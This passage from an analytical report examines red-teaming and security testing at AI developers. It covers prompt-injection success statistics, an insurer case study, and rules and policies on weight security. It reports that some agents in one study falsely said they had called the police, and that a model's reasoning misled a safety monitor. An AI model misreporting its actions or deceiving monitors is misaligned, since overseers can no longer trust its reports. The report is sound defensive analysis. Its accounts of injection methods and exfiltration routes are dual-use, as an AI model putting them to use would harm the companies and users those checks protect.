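If the attacker needed all three weaknesses, the chance of success would be 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10, or one in 2,500. Halving any one of these probabilities would halve the attacker's chance, so the insurer could choose the cheapest repair.

Most real systems combine alternatives and chains. Suppose the insurer holds every payment to a new bank account until a second employee approves it, and this employee misses 25 per cent of false payments. If this check applies to all three routes, the chance of a false payment falls from 29.4 per cent to 7.4 per cent. Halving the employee's error rate would lower it to 3.7 per cent, a larger proportional reduction than any in the table.

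The assumption of independence matters far more for chains than for alternatives. However the three original routes are related, the chance that at least one succeeds must be between 20 per cent, the figure for the help desk alone, and 32 per cent, the sum of all three. The chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from zero to 2 per cent, which is 50 times the estimate obtained by assuming independence and multiplying the three figures.

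A shared cause, such as a busy week, can make two checks fail together. Suppose a storm causes a surge in claims one week in five. In those weeks the help desk gives in to 60 per cent of false callers, and the second employee misses 85 per cent of false payments. In other weeks each fails 10 per cent of the time. Testers who visited on random days would correctly find average failure rates of 20 and 25 per cent. Multiplying these gives an attacker a 5 per cent chance of getting past both checks, but the true figure is 11 per cent, and it rises to 51 per cent for an attacker who waits for a storm.

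The same problem can affect technical safeguards. Claude's browser agents can use one safeguard that looks for suspicious instructions in incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that these fail independently because they act at different points. That makes a joint failure less likely, but a convincing enough story might still get past both, much as Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

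### What a clean result proves

Suppose model red teamers send the insurer's assistant 20 malicious emails and none succeeds. If each email independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is 13.9 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore rules out only success rates above 13.9 per cent.

For more than about 30 attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The insurer would need 149 attempts without a success to support its figure of 2 per cent.

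The 13.9 per cent figure is an upper limit, so the insurer shouldn't combine it with its best guesses for the help desk and the contractor account. Doing so would raise the overall risk from 29.4 to 38.0 per cent and make the model look like a more urgent problem, merely because the insurer had tested it only 20 times. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that using such limits out of caution can backfire in later decisions. They recommend an estimate that also uses other evidence, such as results from similar models.

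Real attempts are rarely independent. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each and the model's strongest safeguards on. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.23 per cent. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count scenarios, in which case an attacker might succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios.

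Another of the company's tests shows why the cautious count is better. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen without the extra safeguards, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded 0.54 per cent of the time overall. All the successes, about 15, came from one scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5 per cent there and zero in the other 13.

Clustering also means that repeated attempts help attackers less than the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against an older model of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100.

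A clean test result in one setting may also reveal little about another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, the attack success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. An insurer that adds a new tool to its assistant should therefore repeat the tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

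Testers' attempts also aren't a random sample of what attackers will try. In July, attackers using a set of attacks maintained by the security company Gray Swan broke Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time. In September, after Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios, Anthropic reported 4.8 per cent for the same model. Newer models may do better, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every test of this kind.

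Tests can also make a model look easier to attack than it is in use. Some of Anthropic's automated attackers practise on the same scenarios used in the test and get hundreds of attempts. A real attacker usually can't see how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated failures may give the attack away.

### Is misleading a model like deceiving a person?

The insurer's assistant reads strangers' messages and can pay out money, much like a junior claims handler. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or web page, to make it do what they want.

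*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes attacking AI as closer to social engineering than to exploiting ordinary software flaws. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, notes that attackers increasingly try to persuade a model and that models behave probabilistically. *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) makes the same comparison and advises testers to repeat each attack and record the conditions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email that read like an ordinary message about a company restructuring. It worked in 50 per cent of tests, so a tester who tried it once could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

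The comparison is most useful for designing defences. OpenAI likens an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds and will sometimes be misled. An employer limits how much such a worker can refund, and can limit an agent in the same way. The insurer could cap the assistant's total payments per day as well as the size of each claim.

Models, like people, also often fail to check a story. In the tests by He and colleagues, attackers might begin with a small request, such as $50 for parking, and work up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. The agents could often check the story with the user's relatives or other sources, but every model checked less than a third of the points it could have. Some also reported calling the police when they hadn't called anyone.

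OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder calls that comparison misleading. One difference is that employees know a customer's letter can't change their employer's rules, while a language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. For this reason, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls models "inherently confusable". It recommends that a model processing someone's message should have only that person's privileges. While reading a customer's email, the insurer's assistant could look up that customer's claim but not anyone else's.

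A flaw in a model also recurs in every copy. If an attacker sends the same message to 100 employees, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being fooled, it fools two on average, and there is a 13 per cent chance that it fools nobody. If the message goes instead to 100 copies of a model, with a 2 per cent chance that it works on that model every time, the average is still two, but the attacker fools either all 100 or none. A message that works only half the time, like OpenAI's example, would still mislead about 50 copies. The attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of a publicly available model without alerting the insurer, which isn't possible with a particular help-desk worker.

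Copies also have an advantage for defenders, because one fix reaches them all. When He and colleagues added safety instructions to GPT-5.4's system prompt, the attacker's success rate fell from 18.1 to 0.6 per cent, a far larger improvement than phishing training produced in San Diego. But even with the safety instructions, the rate was 45 per cent when the attacker's messages also contained direct commands, such as an order to ignore the safety rules. A copy that refuses a malicious email also won't warn the others, as an employee might warn colleagues, unless the company builds a way for it to do so.

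When the models had no added safety instructions, these direct commands raised the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 68.8 per cent but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent. He and colleagues conclude that resisting deception and resisting injected commands are independent abilities. That conclusion is too strong, because the two success rates have a correlation of about 0.65 across the 11 models, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The results still show that a company needs to test both abilities.

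Two studies that directly compared people and agents got conflicting results. Both used dark patterns, website designs that manipulate users, for instance into buying something they don't want. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that people fell for them 31 to 33 per cent of the time and agents more than 70 per cent. *SusBench* (2025) found that people avoided 67.5 per cent of them and the best agent avoided 68.3 per cent. People did about equally well in both studies, so the results differ mainly for agents. Both studies tested models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how today's agents would compare with people.

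### What can a misled agent reach?

How much harm a misled agent can do depends on its permissions. If a malicious email has a 2 per cent chance of obtaining a 900-euro payment, the average loss per email is 18 euros. If it has the same chance of exposing customer records worth 5 million euros, the average loss is 100,000 euros. A model test that reports only the 2 per cent success rate does not show this difference.

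Van Tuyl works for SpecterOps, a company that tests other companies' security, and says its AI tests mostly find familiar mistakes in new systems. Organisations connect a chatbot to email, documents and customer records, and give it more access than it needs. This is expert judgement from a company that sells such tests, and Van Tuyl doesn't say how many tests it is based on.

Van Tuyl gives two examples of chains. In the attack on Salesloft's Drift chatbot, the attackers broke into one environment, obtained credentials, and stole tokens that gave them access to other systems and sensitive data. They did not need to mislead the chatbot. The second attack, which involved the coding agent Cline, combined prompt injection with a weakness in the software supply chain. Testing the model alone could have helped against this attack, but not against the one on Drift.

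### Separate tests or joint exercises?

Fabian and Rosenblatt describe a dedicated AI red team at Google that regularly works with the company's traditional red team. The traditional team might, for example, break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can attack a model from there.

Testing the model and the staff separately is cheaper and easier to repeat than testing them together. Model testers can send thousands of emails to a copy of the assistant and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. Testers who call the help desk need different skills, including knowing when to stop because someone is upset. Separate tests also show which part failed when an attack succeeds. Schneier points out that specialists can each estimate one branch of an attack tree without understanding the rest, so a company can combine their results on paper.

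The disadvantage is that each team may assume the rest of the system is secure. Suppose a caller obtains a library editor's password and publishes a false payment rule, which the assistant then applies. The model testers would consider the assistant's behaviour correct, and the help-desk testers might stop once they had the password. The company would also have much better evidence about the model than about its staff, because testers can easily send 149 emails to a copy of the assistant, but a small help desk that received 149 calls would soon realise it was being tested.

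A joint exercise follows the attack through to the payment. It can reveal that nobody connects the help desk's alarm with the changed rule, or that one tired manager approves both the password reset and the payment. It also gives the defenders practice against a more realistic attack.

But a joint exercise requires several teams to plan together for weeks, more people know the secret, and a mistake on a live system can do more damage. It is also a poor way to measure probabilities. In the storm example, ten joint attempts in randomly chosen weeks would produce at least one success 69 per cent of the time if the true rate were 11 per cent, and 40 per cent of the time if it were 5 per cent. One success in ten attempts would therefore barely help the insurer tell the two rates apart.

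Even a joint exercise leaves some routes of attack untested. Google's rules of engagement limit its AI red team to systems that its parent company fully owns and manages, and forbid bribery, coercion and access to real customer data. These limits are sensible, but they would exclude a supplier's system like the one that may have let Cathedral into Anthropic.

A cheaper option is a relay, in which each team starts from what the previous one achieved. If the help-desk testers obtain an editor's account, the model testers can work out what an attacker could make the assistant do with it. This finds many chains without a long covert operation, though it can't show whether two checks fail at the same time or whether the defenders would connect the warning signs.

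The insurer could therefore test the model after every update and the help desk several times a year. It could also use relays to explore the most dangerous combinations, and hold one joint exercise a year on the chain that could do the most harm. It should run that exercise in a busy week, because the checks are more likely to fail together then.

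## What do laws, standards and company policies require?

Most rules for frontier AI developers require security controls, but few require anyone to test whether staff, buildings and procedures would withstand an attack. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring such tests, but companies choose whether to sign it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their security practices but mostly lets them decide what those practices are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own policies, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of much stricter controls for developers that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

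| Instrument | Does it require tests of people, premises or procedures? | Who must comply? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, including red-teaming of physical access and integrity tests of staff | Companies that sign and whose models pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office receives reports from outside security reviewers |
| SB 53 | No, it requires a published description of controls | Large frontier developers | The public sees the description, and the state receives incident reports |
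| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Only indirectly, through a promise to keep its 2025 protections | Anthropic, voluntarily | The public sees redacted risk reports, and outside reviewers sometimes see more |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | It calls for outside security audits but not for covert tests | OpenAI, voluntarily | Staff see the findings, and the public sees a summary |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Only indirectly, by referring to RAND's security levels | Google DeepMind, voluntarily | Governments may receive information about serious unmitigated risks |
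| SL5 draft, March 2026 | It requires tests of whether data can get out, but no red team exercises | Nobody yet | The draft names no outside reader |

AI developers face nothing like DORA's compulsory tests for financial firms.

### The EU code and California's law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that signs must specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders. It also adopts measures such as phishing filters, background checks on people who could reach unreleased model weights, and regular inspections of sensitive sites for unauthorised people or devices.

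The code also lists ways to check that these measures work, including outside security reviews, red-teaming of network and physical access, and integrity tests of staff. But a company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it has some freedom to decide how much testing the risk requires. Two signatories could therefore test very different amounts. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compare them because it receives descriptions of their security measures and any reports from outside reviewers, but the public may get only a summary.

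SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise of "appropriate physical security" is much harder to break than a promise to test building security twice a year.

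The two instruments also differ in what a company must report after a theft. Under the EU code, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a model without causing either, the company might therefore have to report it under the EU code but not under SB 53. It would probably not have to report a hidden recorder like the one at OpenAI under either.

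Congress has not added a federal requirement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle watch how staff approve changes and grant access. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

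### What the companies promise

A company can commit to more in its own policy than the law requires, but it can also change that policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for regular third-party security audits and public summaries of the findings. It doesn't specify whether auditors should call the help desk or try to enter an office, so a review of documents might be enough.

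The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that could greatly help with mass-casualty weapons and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Level 3 already includes tests of buildings and simulated insiders, so level 4 should too. But the framework recommends only that security be broadly in line with these levels, so a company could adopt most of the controls, skip the tests and still say it had followed the framework.

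### Anthropic's measures of May 2025

Anthropic has published the most detail about its security. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls this involved. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights and blocked unapproved software on staff computers.

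The ASL-3 standard required plans for auditors to check a sample of these controls in operation and for well-known outside red teamers to run broad tests from time to time. Anthropic reports that it used simulated attacks to look for gaps, and that outside auditors suggested important improvements to the design of the controls. It doesn't report what the simulated attackers gained access to, how quickly anyone noticed them, or whether they tried to enter an office or deceive a help desk. It lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as future work, so the controls evidently didn't yet apply everywhere.

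Earlier plans were more specific. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still shows a non-binding list from October 2024 that includes simulated insider attacks, searches for listening devices and red-teaming of physical security. The 2025 report gives no results for any of these.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, but the policy no longer sets out the criteria for audits and red teaming. Anthropic says fixed lists of controls proved too rigid for planning how to protect future models. It prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. This makes it easier to drop a control that is no longer useful, but gives outsiders fewer specific promises to check.

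The new policy requires an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments. A reviewer could confirm that the company published every report it promised without finding out whether an unauthorized visitor could get past reception.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, but they fill only part of this gap. The February *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security but no section on tests of staff or buildings, and the company redacted another appendix entirely. The August *Risk Report* lists weight security among the measures that stop Anthropic's own models from doing harm inside the company. A limit on outgoing data, for example, works against a misaligned model as well as a human thief.

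Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming" in October 2026. The goal was to find ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons, at least as well as everyone in the company's bug bounty combined. This is model red teaming, so it provides no evidence about the security of the company's staff or offices.

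### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". In late 2025 a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Claude runs in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, so those companies' machines hold its weights. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

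The critic complained that Anthropic, in its policy, had promised protection it couldn't deliver. The critic considered such a theft unlikely and didn't think Anthropic was reckless to use the data centres.

Anthropic's staff replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, including the cloud, and also that the threat was out of scope. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had amended the policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. On this view, people at a cloud provider could be insiders too, and an Anthropic employee pointed to CISA's broad definition of an insider, which includes vendors and contractors.

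The critic replied that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, since the policy's list of attackers included "internal employees". The critic had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that Anthropic's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The Anthropic employee disputed that estimate, saying that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights themselves and that the cloud companies didn't have thousands of them. The employee was unsure why the policy referred to access to "systems" instead.

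This answer meant that fewer people count as sophisticated insiders, but it weakened the reply about scope. Under the narrower definition, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to read the weights is not a sophisticated insider. If that manager helps a corporate espionage team, the attack is in scope again, and Anthropic has to show that its protections would stop it. The Anthropic employee guessed that such people would find a theft quite difficult, but wasn't confident.

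Others in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designed its servers to prevent even its most privileged staff from reading customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. That is relevant evidence, but reviewing a design is a weaker test than trying to defeat it with physical access to an opened machine. TEE.fail demonstrated such an attack, extracting keys from some protected machines. Nobody has published a comparable test of the machines that run Claude, so it is still unclear whether Anthropic broke its promise.

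I think the critic read the text more accurately, because the policy lists "internal employees" and treats partners' premises separately, which doesn't suggest that a partner's staff are insiders. But Anthropic was right about priorities, since ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep dangerous help away from terrorists and other small groups, and a rival cloud company is unlikely to supply them with stolen weights.

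The definition determines which scenarios a red team has to test. The testers have to find out what a technician at a rented data centre could do with ten minutes alone at a rack, unless the technician counts as a sophisticated insider. In that case, the company can leave the scenario out and still report that it tested every attacker in scope. The same exclusion covers Anthropic's own engineers who can request access to weights, although they are best placed to copy the weights. Two-person approval still applies to these engineers, but the standard no longer requires the company to show that it would stop them.

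A company can avoid this problem by listing in its scope each role and what that role can reach, such as "a cloud technician with a badge for the server hall". It should then mark each role as tested, untested or excluded, and give a reason. Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the old list of attackers, but the question remains open. Its recommendations for the whole industry now mention "malicious employees and other insiders" with the highest levels of access, but don't specify whether those others include a cloud provider's staff.

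These recommendations apply to models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had reached that threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The policy recommends controls that would bind even a developer's chief executive, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations on its own.

### The SL5 standard

A non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier laboratories wrote the SL5 draft. The draft aims to let developers defend against top-priority operations by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. It adds to the controls in NIST's SP 800-53.

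Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into five sensitivity levels by how much the person could do to the most important models. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the third level, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. These rules might have exposed Linwei Ding's start-up sooner if he had answered honestly. At the top two levels, the employer also interviews the person and their referees. It rescreens people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13.

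The buildings resemble government facilities for handling intelligence. Any system that can access protected models must sit inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure with soundproofing, shielding against stray signals and, where safety rules allow, no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops others from following them in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

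A limit on the network connection would stop anyone from sending the weights out quickly. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives, which shifts some of the risk from the network to the people who handle the drives. A red team should test those people as well as the network, for example by having a willing employee request a drive for a transfer that nobody has approved.

The draft doesn't require that test. It has no red-team control of its own. Its closest requirement is to run "exfiltration tests", which check whether data can leave the system, and the company decides how often to run them. A company could comply by trying to send a dummy file through the network. The finished standard is supposed to build on existing government baselines, one of which, FedRAMP High, already includes red team exercises. For now, the draft is less explicit about testing people than RAND's fourth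 level, under which testers try to smuggle out the weights.

The draft would also let the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify a building, whereas a government body normally accredits intelligence facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because an officer who refuses to certify a new building may delay a model worth billions. A covert entry test by an outside team would help, provided that the officer can't choose the team or suppress its report. The shielding and walls would still need a separate inspection, because a team that enters through the door may never test them.

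The task force is also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help, and whether they can legally monitor employees closely enough in states such as California and Illinois. These doubts are another reason for testing, because a company that can't be sure all its staff are trustworthy needs to know what an untrustworthy employee could do.

### Should companies publish their results?

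Publishing the results of a security test can help attackers. A report that a side entrance has no guard after 10 p.m. is useful to a burglar until someone posts a guard there. But if a company publishes nothing, customers, regulators and the public have to take its word that it ran the tests and fixed the weaknesses. The company may also test less, since nobody outside will notice.

Disclosure and security conflict only partly, because attackers and outsiders mostly need different information. A thief wants to know which door, supplier and cover story worked. An outsider who wants to judge the company needs to know who ran the test, what it covered, how often the testers succeeded and how long the defenders took to notice. GAO published how often guards missed prohibited items, and CISA described its test attacks in detail without naming the organisations it tested.

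A developer could publish a redacted summary once it has fixed the weaknesses. For example, if testers obtained three passwords in 12 calls to its help desk, and another 12 calls all failed after the developer changed its rules, the summary could give these figures but leave out the stories the callers told. Readers could then work out that the retest rules out only a success rate above about 22 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, if the calls were independent.

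A summary can still mislead if the company chooses which tests to include. If it runs five tests and testers have an even chance of getting in each time, there is a 97 per cent chance that they will fail at least once, giving the company a clean result to publish. To prevent this, the company could give an outside reviewer its plan before each test and report the outcome of every test, including any it stopped early.

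Reviewers can also read information that is withheld from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. The company has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess.

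The terms of a review affect how far readers can trust it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, but readers can't be sure that a harsher review would have been published. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

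That right is valuable because it lets readers tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main evidence, but it doesn't let them check that evidence. In a companion assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR reported that the company had redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

These reviews concern the behaviour and abilities of AI models. A team that is good at judging models may know little about guards, locks or help desks, so a developer would need different reviewers for tests of its people and premises. Anthropic's policy also requires a full external review only when a risk report covers highly capable models and omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Any of three groups can decide that a report meets that description: the company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.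 The trust can also request a review of any risk report.

A regulator that receives test reports can demand repairs, which a reviewer usually can't. But an agency that holds every developer's reports becomes a target itself. Governments lose secrets too, as when attackers stole personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. A regulator could reduce this risk by reading the full reports on the companies' premises and keeping only a summary and a list of repairs with deadlines.

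Even inside a company, sharing a report more widely brings more scrutiny but also raises the risk of a leak. Anthropic used to require that its risk reports be available in full to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has guaranteed the full version to at least 200 employees and given the rest a version with minimal redactions. The same compromise would suit a red team's report. The people who must fix the weaknesses need the details, and enough others should see the findings that a manager can't quietly suppress them.
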